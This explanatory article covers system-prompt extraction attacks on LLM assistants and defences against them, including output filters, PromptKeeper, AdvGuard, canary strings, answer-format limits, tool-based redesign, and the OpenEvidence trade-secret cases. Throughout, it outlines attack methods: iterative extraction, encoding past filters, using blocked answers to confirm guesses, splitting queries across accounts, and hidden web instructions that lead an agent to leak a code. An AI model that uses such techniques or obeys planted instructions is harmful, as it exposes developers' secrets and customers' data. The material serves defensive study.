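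A more recent test seems to contradict this. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets in a system prompt and had an attacking program send up to 5,000 requests, revising them based on the answers. Every defence that relied on instructions to the model failed within 277 rounds of ten requests. A filter that blocked any answer containing a piece of the prompt leaked nothing in three runs of 5,000 requests each.

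But the researchers detected leaks by searching the answers for the secrets and for runs of words from the prompt, almost exactly as the filter does. The filter had therefore already blocked any leak they could have counted, and they would not have counted an encoded secret as a leak. The attacking program also learned from these scores, which did little to steer it towards encoded requests. Deep and colleagues, most of whom work for a company that sells AI security testing, acknowledge that encoding and paraphrase can get past their filter. Their result is good evidence that a filter stops exact copies of a password or key, which makes it a useful first layer of protection that takes little computing.

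### How PromptKeeper tests an answer

A filter could compare meanings instead of words, but it can still miss leaks. *PromptKeeper* (Jiang, Jin and He, 2024) tested one such filter, which missed leaks in French because its measure of meaning came from mostly English text. The paper proposed looking instead at how predictable the answer was to the model that wrote it.

When a model copies its prompt, it can usually predict each next token with high confidence. PromptKeeper measures this with the answer's mean log-likelihood:

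M(r) = (1/n) · Σ log P(r_i | p, q, r_1 … r_{i−1})

Here p is the system prompt, q the question, and r_1 to r_n the tokens of the answer. If the model gave every token a probability of 90 per cent, M is −0.11. If it gave every token 50 per cent, M is −0.69. The defence works like this:

1. Before launch, the developer collects answers to requests meant to make the model disclose the prompt, and other answers that the model writes without having the prompt.
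2. The developer calculates M for every answer and fits a bell curve to each group.
3. When a customer asks something, the model writes an answer as usual, and the application calculates M.
4. The application divides the height of the "leak" curve at that value by the height of the "no leak" curve. If this ratio is below a threshold c, it sends the answer.
5. Otherwise it discards the answer and has the model write another one using a dummy prompt, a generic text of similar length with nothing confidential in it.

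The developer chooses c so that a fixed share α of leaks falls below it and is missed. Jiang and colleagues mostly use α = 0.05. In many other statistical tests, α is the rate of false alarms. Here, that rate depends on how much the two curves overlap.

Suppose leaking answers score −0.3 on average and ordinary answers −0.7, each with a standard deviation of 0.15. To miss only 5 per cent of leaks, the application has to flag every answer above about −0.55, which includes 15 per cent of ordinary answers. To miss only 1 per cent, it has to flag 37 per cent of ordinary answers. If the standard deviation of ordinary answers is twice as large, the −0.55 cut-off flags about 30 per cent of them instead of 15.

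In the researchers' own tests, the method protected prompts well without many such problems. They attacked Llama 3.1 8B with 16 extraction requests for each of 79 prompts from GPT Store applications. Without a defence, the answers scored 31 out of 100 on BLEU, the measure of overlapping wording. With PromptKeeper they scored 1.2, close to the 0.3 scored by a model with no prompt. PromptKeeper protected less consistently against inversion, which reconstructs the prompt from answers to harmless questions. On Mistral 7B, it lowered the score only from 8.0 to 5.3, while the model scored 1.8 with no prompt.

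Yang and colleagues found a much larger drop in answer quality when they tested PromptKeeper on LeakBench. They attribute this to false alarms. PromptKeeper works best when the likelihoods of ordinary answers cluster closely, but LeakBench contains open-ended questions whose answers vary widely. The kitchenware shop would probably have the same problem if its customers asked for recipes as well as refunds.

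PromptKeeper also needs the probability of every token, which many companies that rent out closed models do not provide. The developer has to fit new curves whenever the prompt changes. Jiang and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, though nothing in the method depends on size.

### When a refusal confirms a guess

PromptKeeper writes a new answer instead of refusing because a refusal can reveal what the filter is protecting. Jiang and colleagues demonstrated this with an assistant that drafts emails of at most 100 words. An attacker tells it to ignore its task and repeat a sentence containing a guess at the limit. If the guess is far from 100, the assistant repeats the sentence. If the guess is close, the filter detects a leak and returns nothing. The attacker can find the limit by trying guesses from 20 to 200 and seeing which ones are blocked.

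An exact filter makes this attack easier because it never makes a mistake. If the shop blocks every answer containing 4172, a bargain hunter can ask the assistant to repeat lists of 100 possible codes. Finding the list that contains the code takes at most 99 messages, and repeatedly halving that list takes seven more. The filter would reveal the code within 106 messages, even if the model never disclosed it.

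Even without a filter, models can reveal in the same way whether a guess is correct. MiMo v2.6 Pro did this in the test by Zoppi Serpa and colleagues, despite instructions not to confirm or deny guesses.

With a dummy prompt, the assistant in the email example repeated the sentence for every guess, including the correct one. The model writing the second answer was never given the limit, so it had no basis for treating 100 differently from 150.

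The switch may still be noticeable, because the dummy prompt also lacks everything else the assistant should know. A customer could ask the kitchenware shop's assistant to name its employer and then repeat a list of codes. If it fails to name the shop only when the list contains 4172, the customer has found the code. Restarting the answer could also cause a delay that reveals the switch. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by checking the text as the model writes it and switching prompts partway through. They demonstrated the method on only one prompt and one kind of guess, so we don't know how well it would withstand someone looking for these signs.

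### Filtering the questions

An application can also try to recognise extraction attempts before they reach the model, but general security tools are often poor at this. Yang and colleagues tried DataSentinel, a prompt-injection detector, on the extraction requests in LeakBench, and it caught only 38.3 per cent. DataSentinel looks for text meant to give the model a different task, whereas many extraction requests ask about the existing one. Deep and colleagues tested a defence that combined a list of forbidden patterns with a second model that screened each message. It failed after 39 rounds, sooner than any other defence in their long test.

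One reason is that a filter often checks each message separately. A question about which refunds the shop's assistant can approve is harmless, but 40 variations on it from one customer are suspicious. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, October 2026) introduced AdvGuard, which looks for such patterns across a conversation.

AdvGuard first gives each question to a small language model, trained on examples of extraction requests, which estimates the risk on a scale from 0 to 1. It blocks any question that scores above 0.8. It converts each remaining question into a vector that represents its meaning, finds the most similar earlier question from the same session, and links the two if they are similar enough. To set this threshold, the researchers measured how closely 10,000 unrelated, harmless questions resemble one another.

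Over time, related questions form a connected group. AdvGuard scores the group C by adding up the similarities of its links:

s_C = Σ w_ij

where w_ij is the similarity between linked questions i and j. Once a group has 30 questions, a statistical test checks whether its score is unusually high compared with the others. A high score alone doesn't prove an attack, because someone revising a wedding speech also asks many similar questions.

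The last stage uses the shape of the group, because four links with a similarity of 0.8 add up to 3.2 whether each question follows from the previous one or all of them are variations on a single question. AdvGuard turns every link into a point and connects the points whose links share a question. Questions that each follow from the previous one form a chain, while variations on a single question produce a group in which every point connects to every other. A graph neural network, which learns from such patterns of connections, classifies the group. If it identifies an attack, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

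### How well AdvGuard works

Nayan and colleagues mixed questions from four attack methods with nine times as many harmless ones. AdvGuard caught between 91.14 and 100 per cent of the attack questions (its recall) and blocked at most 3.4 per cent of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). The two existing filters they tested did worst on the LeakAgent attack, catching only about 35 and 72 per cent of its questions. AdvGuard still caught nearly all the attack questions when the researchers tested it on a method they had left out of its training data.

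They also let two automated attacks, PLeak and LeakAgent, revise their requests in response to the defended system. The table shows the range of results across four models. The second column is the share of prompts that the attacker's reconstruction contained in full, and the third is similarity in meaning, where 1 means identical.

| Defence | Full prompt recovered | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|
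| None | 74–98% | 0.81–0.99 |
| Reminders before and after the question | 37–95% | 0.64–0.99 |
| Output filter | 9–33% | 0.33–0.63 |
| PromptKeeper | 0–3% | 0.01–0.22 |
| AdvGuard | 1–9% | 0.02–0.25 |

AdvGuard did about as well as PromptKeeper and much better than a plain output filter, without access to the prompt, the answers or the model's probabilities, so a company that rents a closed model could use it. It added 33 milliseconds per question on average, and about 99 milliseconds or more for the slowest 1 per cent, which a customer would hardly notice.

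AdvGuard notifies the user when it denies a request. Unlike a refusal from an output filter, this message can't confirm a guess, because AdvGuard has no access to the secret and handles right and wrong guesses the same way. However, an attacker can still learn from the message which wordings to avoid.

These results may overstate the protection against a patient human or a capable agent. PLeak and LeakAgent adapt to the answers they get, but neither is designed to make its questions look unrelated. The four models, which included GPT-2 from 2019, were small and mostly dated, and all the questions were in English.

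The threshold of 30 questions also leaves a large gap, because only the first stage runs until a group reaches that size. That stage caught 95 to 99.7 per cent of questions in one test with many explicit attacks, but only 69 per cent when the researchers tested it alone on attacks mixed into long conversations. Zheng and colleagues' agent made at most 20 attempts per model, so it would have finished before the later stages began.

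Nayan and colleagues say that AdvGuard does not cover attackers who work together across accounts. An attacker with five accounts could therefore ask 20 questions from each without forming a group of 30. They also exclude side channels such as response times, and instructions that arrive only in retrieved documents or tool results, which never pass through the filter as questions. They claim a measured reduction in leakage but no formal guarantee of secrecy.

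### What a 3.4 per cent false-positive rate means in practice

A false-positive rate of 3.4 per cent matters because most customers of a kitchenware shop are not trying to steal its prompt. If the assistant receives one million harmless questions, AdvGuard could wrongly block up to 34,000 of them.

Suppose attackers send another 1,000 questions, and AdvGuard catches 91 per cent of them. The share of blocked questions that really are attacks is

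910 / (910 + 34,000) = 2.6 per cent

So about 97 of every 100 blocks would affect an innocent customer. In the researchers' tests, where one question in ten was an attack, the same rates would make about 25 of every 100 blocks wrong. The results differ because attacks are much rarer in the shop.

The shop's actual rate could be much lower, since AdvGuard blocked no harmless questions in some tests. But the rate reached 3.4 per cent on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The later stages also block the rest of a session, so one mistake can leave a customer without help. The shop might do better to pass suspicious sessions to staff than to cut them off.

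### Limiting length, format and number of answers

The application can also limit how much information leaks without deciding whether any particular message is an attack. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* shows that the total leakage is at most the number of answers times the most information one answer can carry, so the shop can lower this limit by reducing either.

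For the 1,000-token prompt in the earlier example, limiting answers to 50 tokens of free text barely helps, because four answers could still be enough to leak it all. Limiting the format is far more effective. If the assistant can only direct customers to one of five departments, leaking the whole prompt takes at least 1,293 answers. At 20 messages a day, one account would need at least 65 days, but someone with 100 accounts could finish in less than a day.

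These limits protect a long prompt much better than a short secret. The five-department assistant could in principle reveal the four-digit code in six answers, well within the daily limit. And a shop that wants its assistant to discuss recipes cannot restrict it to five possible replies.

Hiding unnecessary output inconveniences customers less. *Bits Leaked per Query* reports that showing a model's reasoning or its token probabilities adds about half a bit of leakage per query. For an assistant that otherwise leaks 0.05 bits per answer, the extra half bit would cut the minimum number of answers needed to extract the discount code from 266 to 25. The shop can withhold token probabilities because its customers have little use for them.

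Message limits also make other filters more useful. To avoid detection, an attacker may have to ask only innocuous questions that each reveal little, and the limits make that strategy slow.

### Canary strings

A canary string is a random marker that a developer puts in confidential text to detect a leak. If the shop adds a string of 16 random letters and digits to its prompt and later finds it in an answer or on a bargain-hunting forum, the prompt has almost certainly leaked. A different string in each version would also show which version leaked.

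*Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) uses canaries to protect the documents that an application retrieves for its model. It reports that models almost never produce these strings when answering normal questions, because the strings are unrelated to the task. False alarms should therefore be very rare, unlike with AdvGuard or PromptKeeper. A canary may also survive translation, since a random string has no equivalent in another language.

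The main problem with these filters is that they miss leaks. Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, tested the canary checks in Vigil and Rebuff, two security tools that put the marker at the start of the system prompt. Neither tool detected any of the prompt leaks with its default settings. A model can repeat its instructions but leave out the meaningless string at the top. Comparing the answer with the prompt itself avoids this problem but takes more computing, and neither method works if the model encodes the whole text.

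The application can block an answer that contains the canary if it checks before sending. If the shop finds the canary on a forum, version 12 has already leaked, but the shop can cancel the discount code and replace the prompt.

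## What should be kept out of the prompt, and when is secrecy worth having?

A developer should keep out of a system prompt anything that would do serious harm if a customer read it. Filters, training and vectors can make a leak less likely, but none of them makes it safe to put a working discount code in the context window. The kitchenware shop can store the discount code and enforce its refund limit elsewhere. The remaining instructions may still have commercial value, so the shop has to decide whether to hide or publish them.

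### From system prompt leakage to hidden context exposure

In its 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models, OWASP advised developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. Putting a database password in the prompt is a mistake, as is relying on the model to enforce rules about who may see which records, and hiding the prompt better would fix neither. OWASP also expects attackers to work out many of the prompt's rules by using the application, without seeing the prompt itself.

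One of OWASP's examples is less convincing. A bank's chatbot has a prompt that limits transactions to $5,000 a day, and OWASP warns that attackers who learn the limit can get around it. But they can do so only if the bank relies on the chatbot to enforce the limit, rather than having its servers check every transaction. The bank may well publish the limit in its terms anyway.

In August, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its LLM Top 10, which renamed "System Prompt Leakage" to "Hidden Context Exposure" and moved it from seventh place to eighth. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), a vote among practitioners determined 75 per cent of the ranking, and data from 6,639 real incidents determined the rest. The entry now covers everything in the context window that users are not supposed to see, including tool descriptions and retrieved policy documents. OWASP tells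 developers to assume that hidden context is "discoverable" and to treat none of it as secret, in a passage quoted in Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

The new entry treats exposure mainly as something that makes other attacks worse. Invicti reports that OWASP rates its severity from informational to critical, and that it is critical when a leak could help an attacker run their own code or extract large amounts of data. For the shop, leaking an instruction to be friendly would be at the bottom of this scale, and leaking a key to its payment account would be near the top.

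### Redesigning the shop's assistant

The shop could shorten its prompt to this: "You are the friendly assistant of a kitchenware shop. If a customer wants a refund, call the refund tool and tell them the result. If a customer reports a late delivery, call the late-order tool." Ordinary software does the rest. Suppose a customer asks for $80 back because a pan arrived cracked:

1. The model requests the refund tool and supplies an order number and the amount.
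2. The refund service takes the customer's identity from the login, not from the model, and confirms that the order belongs to that customer.
3. It checks that the customer paid at least $80 and that all refunds on the order, including this one, total no more than $100.
4. If the checks succeed, the service sends the payment, using a key that only it can read.
5. The model receives the word "approved" or "declined" and writes a reply.

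The second step stops a customer from persuading the model to refund someone else's order. The third step has to count earlier refunds, or a customer could split a $500 claim into five claims of $100.

The late-order tool works in a similar way. It compares the delivery record with the promised date and creates a discount code only if the order was late. The code works once and only for that customer's account, so other people can't use it if it is posted on a bargain-hunting forum. The shop no longer needs a shared code such as 4172.

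The table compares what an attacker gains if the whole context window leaks before any tool has run. It assumes the developer of the original assistant had also put the payment key in a tool description.

| | Original assistant | Redesigned assistant |
|---|---|---|
| **Refund limit** | The attacker learns the limit and can try to talk the model past it | The attacker learns that a refund tool exists, and the server still enforces the limit |
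| **Discount code** | Anyone can use it until the shop cancels it | The context window contains no code |
| **Payment key** | The attacker can use the shop's payment account directly | The context window contains no key |
| **Tone and tool names** | A competitor can copy them, and an attacker can use them to plan an injection | The same |

In the redesign, no code exists until the late-order tool approves a customer. Before then, nothing the model reads depends on a code, so the customer can't learn anything about it, however many questions they ask. The redesign therefore satisfies noninterference, the condition under which a system leaks nothing about a secret, until the tool approves the customer. No instruction to the model could guarantee this.

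The refund limit is different, because a customer can still find it by submitting claims. The redesign makes the limit safe to know, but customers who know it can still keep a dishonest claim under it, and the model can still request an $80 refund for a pan that never cracked. To catch false claims, the shop needs photographs, spot checks or a member of staff.

After the redesign, an intruder who wants to raise the limit to $10,000 has to change the refund service or its settings, so the shop should apply its signatures and approval rules there as well as to the prompt.

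### Why a secret is exposed again once the model reads it

Moving a secret out of the system prompt doesn't help if the application puts it back into the context window. A developer might store a discount code in a database but have the application fetch it at the start of every conversation, in case the model needs it. Every customer would then be talking to a model that has the code in its context and could reveal it, even though the prompt file doesn't contain it.

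In *Hidden Context Exposure* (2026), an engineer writing as Eric tested whether a secret's location in a model's context affects disclosure. He wrote a made-up policy containing three facts and gave it to an open model, Gemma 4, in one of four places: the system prompt, a block labelled as developer instructions, a retrieved note or a tool description. He asked the model to reconstruct the policy five times for each location, and it correctly stated at least two of the three facts in 19 of the 20 answers. When he asked only for an ordinary summary, none of another 20 answers disclosed the policy.

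The experiment used only one model and is too small to show which location is safest. But it does not support the idea that a tool description hides text better than a system prompt. The policy included a marker string. An exact search for it missed nine of the 19 leaks because the model had put backslashes before the underscores, and a simple output filter would have missed them too.

Credentials often reach the model through tools. Auth0's *Want AI Agents That Don't Spill Secrets?* explains that an application sends the model a description of each tool and its inputs, so a key that a developer writes into the description is sent too, with no error or log entry. The shop's refund service is safer because the model names the action and separate software adds the key. OWASP's separate list for servers that offer tools to models, which Practical DevSecOps summarises, also recommends credentials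 that expire quickly and permit only a narrow set of actions.

If the late-order tool checks the delivery record before it returns the code, only a customer entitled to the code can extract it from the conversation. But the application resends the earlier messages to the model with every request, so the code stays in the context window for the rest of the conversation. If the assistant later reads a web page with a hidden instruction, it might send the code to the page's owner. The shop can avoid this by emailing the code to the customer and telling the model only that it has done so.

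A useful rule is to put only what the current customer is allowed to see in the context window. This also applies to other customers' records and any notes the assistant keeps between conversations.

### What secrecy is still good for

OWASP's advice is about designing secure applications, but a prompt can be worth hiding for commercial reasons even when no one's security depends on it. OpenEvidence, an American company that runs an assistant for doctors, called its system prompt one of its "crown jewels" in its *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) against a competitor. It argued that developers write such prompts after studying the market, their users and the gaps in competitors' products, and that this work provides much of a company's advantage.

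The argument is plausible for a prompt that took months of testing to write, since a competitor could copy it in a minute. But OpenEvidence also told the court that its product stands out because it draws on new medical research as journals publish it, and a competitor with the prompt would still lack that supply of research. The shop's three sentences have almost no commercial value, because anyone could write something similar.

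Secrecy is also useful for rules that people can evade once they know them. Suppose the shop sends a claim to its staff if the customer has already made two claims in 90 days. A fraudster who learns this will stop at two. Enforcing the rule on a server can't prevent that, but it keeps the rule out of the context window, so the fraudster would have to discover it by experiment, probably using several accounts.

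Some rules, such as a description of how scripted refund scams tend to sound, need a language model to apply them. The shop can give these rules to a second model that reads each message, answers only "review" or "continue", and never writes to the customer. Each decision then reveals at most one bit about the rules.

Attackers may also use a hidden prompt for reconnaissance, which means learning how a system works before attacking it. *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (Meiri, 2026) lists what they look for, including the available tools, the permissions of different users and the requests that the assistant refuses. Meiri warns that an assistant may refuse to disclose sensitive information but still describe its tools and limits. Researchers at Akamai, where Meiri works, examined more than 170 real assistants. Akamai sells a product that detects questions about these details,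 and Meiri gives no figures for how often the answers led to a successful attack.

SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* gives an example of reconnaissance doing serious harm. A support chatbot's prompt says that customers with a certain code in their account belong to the premium tier. An attacker who reads the prompt uses that code to pose as a premium customer. The attack works because the application accepts the code without checking who sent it. If the application looked up each customer's tier itself, the same leak would reveal only the company's names for its tiers.

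Hiding the prompt therefore makes sense as a way to delay competitors and attackers, provided that the application stays safe once they have it. The shop can, with little effort, keep the prompt on its server, tell the model not to recite it and block word-for-word copies. It would be harder to justify a defence that makes the answers worse, such as some of the vector methods, to protect three ordinary sentences. A company about to launch a product might reasonably use stronger defences for a few weeks.

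### How to tell whether someone has copied a prompt

After a leak, the developer should first cancel any exposed codes and keys, because deleting a public copy doesn't remove the copies that other people have saved. If the prompt has commercial value, the developer may also want to know whether a competitor is using it. The competitor's prompt is hidden too, so the developer has to judge from the answers the competitor's product gives.

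Roman Levin and colleagues introduced a statistical test for this in 2025, called Prompt Detective. The task is known as prompt membership inference. The developer puts the same questions to the competitor's assistant and to a model running the developer's own prompt, and collects several answers to each. A program turns every answer into a vector that represents its meaning and averages the vectors in each group. If a and b are the two averages, the difference between the groups is

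T = 1 − cos(a, b)

The program then shuffles the answers to each question between the two groups at random and recalculates T, and repeats this many times. If both assistants use the same prompt and model, the labels are arbitrary and the real T should look like the shuffled ones. With B shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles with T at least as large as the real one) / (1 + B)

If only 4 of 999 shuffles produce a difference as large as the real one, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005, which is strong evidence that the two assistants differ.

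The test can give stronger evidence that a competitor didn't copy a prompt than that it did. A high p-value means only that the test found no difference, possibly because the developer collected too few answers. A low p-value doesn't rule out copying either, since the competitor might run the stolen prompt on another model. Levin and colleagues found that even small changes to a prompt produce detectably different answers, so a competitor could also avoid a match by rewording a few lines. To make a stronger case, the developer could check whether the competitor's answers are much closer to those from the stolen prompt than to those from other prompts for the same job.

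A prompt watermark gives more direct evidence. The developer builds an unusual response into the prompt and later checks whether another assistant gives it. PromptCARE, which Hongwei Yao and colleagues introduced in 2023, optimises a prompt so that a secret trigger in the question makes the model favour certain words in its answer. They tested it on BERT, RoBERTa and OPT-1.3b, all far smaller than the models behind current assistants.

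The shop could make a simple watermark by hand. Its prompt might tell the assistant to recommend cherry wood whenever a customer asks about a spoon for stirring cold marmalade. Suppose an assistant without this prompt would do so one time in 50. If the shop includes four such rules on unrelated subjects, the chance that an assistant without the prompt follows all four is (1/50)^4, or about one in six million.

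A watermark made of odd rules works best against a careless thief who copied the prompt's exact wording. A more careful thief with the full text can spot the rules and delete them, and someone who reconstructed the prompt from ordinary answers would probably have missed them. A watermark also shows only that the text was copied, and the developer still needs a legal claim to act on it.

### Trade-secret law and the OpenEvidence cases

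In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. The Act counts misrepresentation as an improper means, but not reverse engineering, which is working out how a product was made by studying it.

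Someone extracting a prompt studies a product by using it as the public can, but often gives the model a false story. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), a law firm, asks whether information can still be a trade secret if the model freely outputs it. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a US appeals court held that using a program to collect a huge number of insurance quotes could be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote. A developer could make a similar argument against someone who assembles a prompt from hundreds of harmless answers.

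OpenEvidence's lawsuit against Pathway Medical, a Canadian competitor, could have tested these questions. In February 2025 OpenEvidence alleged that a co-founder of Pathway had used a Florida medical professional's identification number to open an account and had tried dozens of times to extract the system prompt. It sued for theft of trade secrets, computer fraud and breach of contract, among other claims, but acknowledged that it did not know how much Pathway had obtained. Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case. It called the complaint speculation meant to thwart competition, according to the summary in Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Pathway Medical, Inc. et al* (2025).

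The court never decided who was right. Doximity, which OpenEvidence was also suing over similar allegations, bought Pathway. In October 2025 OpenEvidence withdrew the Pathway suit but kept the right to file it again, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). OpenEvidence planned to pursue the allegations in the Doximity case instead.

OpenEvidence later dropped its trade-secret claims in that case too. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence, Doximity Advance Dispute Over AI Platform Access* reports that Judge Richard Stearns let the claims of computer fraud, breach of contract and unjust enrichment go ahead, along with Doximity's counterclaims. On 15 October 2026 the three companies told the court they had agreed in principle to settle, according to Manganis (2026) in *Medical AI Platforms Report Settlement Amid Discovery Battle*. Hughes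 (2026) confirmed the settlement five days later in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*. OpenEvidence's third suit, against Vera Health, also settled on undisclosed terms, according to iatroX's *OpenEvidence vs Vera Health*.

The cases therefore leave open whether a system prompt that a chatbot discloses can be a trade secret. The computer-fraud and contract claims got further, and a company can base such claims on how someone gained access instead of on whether the prompt was still secret. OpenEvidence could cite the fact that it restricted full access to licensed professionals. The shop would have a much weaker case because its assistant answers anyone who opens the website.

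The requirement of reasonable measures could also be hard to meet. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026*, a legal guide, predicts that courts in the region that includes Massachusetts will keep asking which contractual and technical limits the owner imposed. It notes that OpenEvidence could not simply lock its prompt away, because the product has to use it. A developer who wants the option of suing should probably require users to accept terms that forbid extraction, and keep records of its technical defences.

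In January 2026, a court applied this requirement strictly in *Trinidad v. OpenAI*, although the facts were different. A user claimed that OpenAI had taken ideas she developed in its public chatbot. Her trade-secret claim failed because she had voluntarily given the ideas to a company with no duty to keep them confidential, as Mondaq's *Trinidad v. OpenAI* explains. A defendant accused of extracting a prompt might argue that the developer did much the same by letting a public chatbot answer strangers. The developer could reply that it never meant to disclose the prompt, whereas the user shared her ideas on purpose.

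### The case for publishing the prompt

A company that publishes its system prompt loses nothing when someone extracts it. Readers can also compare a supposed leak with the official text, since the model might have made the leak up. Anthropic publishes its chatbot's main instructions and remains one of the leading AI companies, so most of its commercial value is probably in the model rather than the prompt.

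The public also has an interest in what these instructions contain. WhatsApp's users could find out about the instruction not to recommend a data protection authority only because a bug put it in the help pages. If companies published such rules, users could object to them and regulators could ask about them. Customers of the kitchenware shop would benefit in a smaller way from knowing how the assistant handles refunds.

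The US government accepts prompt disclosure as one form of evidence when it buys language models. President Trump's Executive Order 14319, signed in July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The second principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order directed the White House budget office to let vendors meet this transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents.

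The order doesn't force vendors to publish their prompts, since they can provide other documents instead and can give whatever they provide to the agency alone. A prompt is also incomplete evidence of neutrality, because training can give a model political leanings that don't appear in its prompt.

Publication can be partial. The shop could publish its three sentences and keep its rule about repeated claims on the server. It should say that it has left something out, because readers might otherwise assume the published text is everything that governs the assistant.

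### How outsiders could verify the prompt that is running

A published prompt needs integrity at least as much as a hidden one, because people rely on it. The line missing from Grok's published prompts suggests that a company can change the live prompt but not the public copy. Readers are then worse off than if they had never seen a prompt. Outsiders need to know that the company published the text, that everyone sees the same version and that the chatbot is using it.

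A digital signature shows who published a prompt, so the company that signed it cannot later deny having issued it unless it claims that someone stole its key. But the company could publish one signed prompt and run a different one.

A public log makes it harder to show different people different versions of a system prompt. The log's operator hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until one value, the root, remains. To prove that version 12 is in a log of about a million entries, the operator needs to supply only 20 hashes, one for each level of pairing, or 640 bytes. If the operator altered or deleted an old entry, the root would no longer match the one that outsiders had saved. Independent observers have to compare their roots regularly, because otherwise the operator could keep two separate logs. Web browsers already rely on such logs to detect fraudulent website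 certificates.

To connect the log to the live chatbot, the company could use hardware attestation:

1. The company logs the hashes of the prompt, the model and the code that assembles the context window, since that code could add instructions of its own.
2. The isolated hardware loads all three, and the chip signs their hashes together with a public key whose private half never leaves that hardware.
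3. The customer's app checks the chip's signature and looks for the hashes in the log.
4. If they match, the app encrypts the customer's message with that public key.

Without the last step, the company could show the customer a machine that runs what the company claims, then send the message to a different one. The company doesn't have to publish the model, since the model's hash is enough to reveal a change.

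Apple uses much of this design for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for its devices. It records the servers' software in a public log, and a customer's device sends data only to servers that can prove they are running software listed in the log. The same approach could cover a system prompt if the hardware also hashed the prompt.

Attestation is weaker when the company being checked owns the machines. In October 2025 academic researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that uses inexpensive equipment attached to a server's memory to extract attestation keys from machines with recent Intel processors. A company with such a key could sign false statements about what its servers run. Outsiders would have more reason to trust the attestation if an independent cloud provider operated the hardware.

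An outsider can also test the chatbot without special hardware if the same model is available through an API. A researcher can run the model with the published prompt and use Prompt Detective to compare its answers with the live chatbot's. A clear difference would show that something other than the published prompt and model was affecting the chatbot's answers, though it could be an unpublished tool or a search result. The test cannot rule out a hidden instruction that applies only to a subject the researcher didn't ask about.

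A company can use much of the same machinery for a prompt it wants to keep secret. It can log a salted commitment, which is a hash of the prompt combined with a secret random number, and have the hardware confirm that the live prompt matches the commitment. Customers could then see when the prompt changed without being able to read it.
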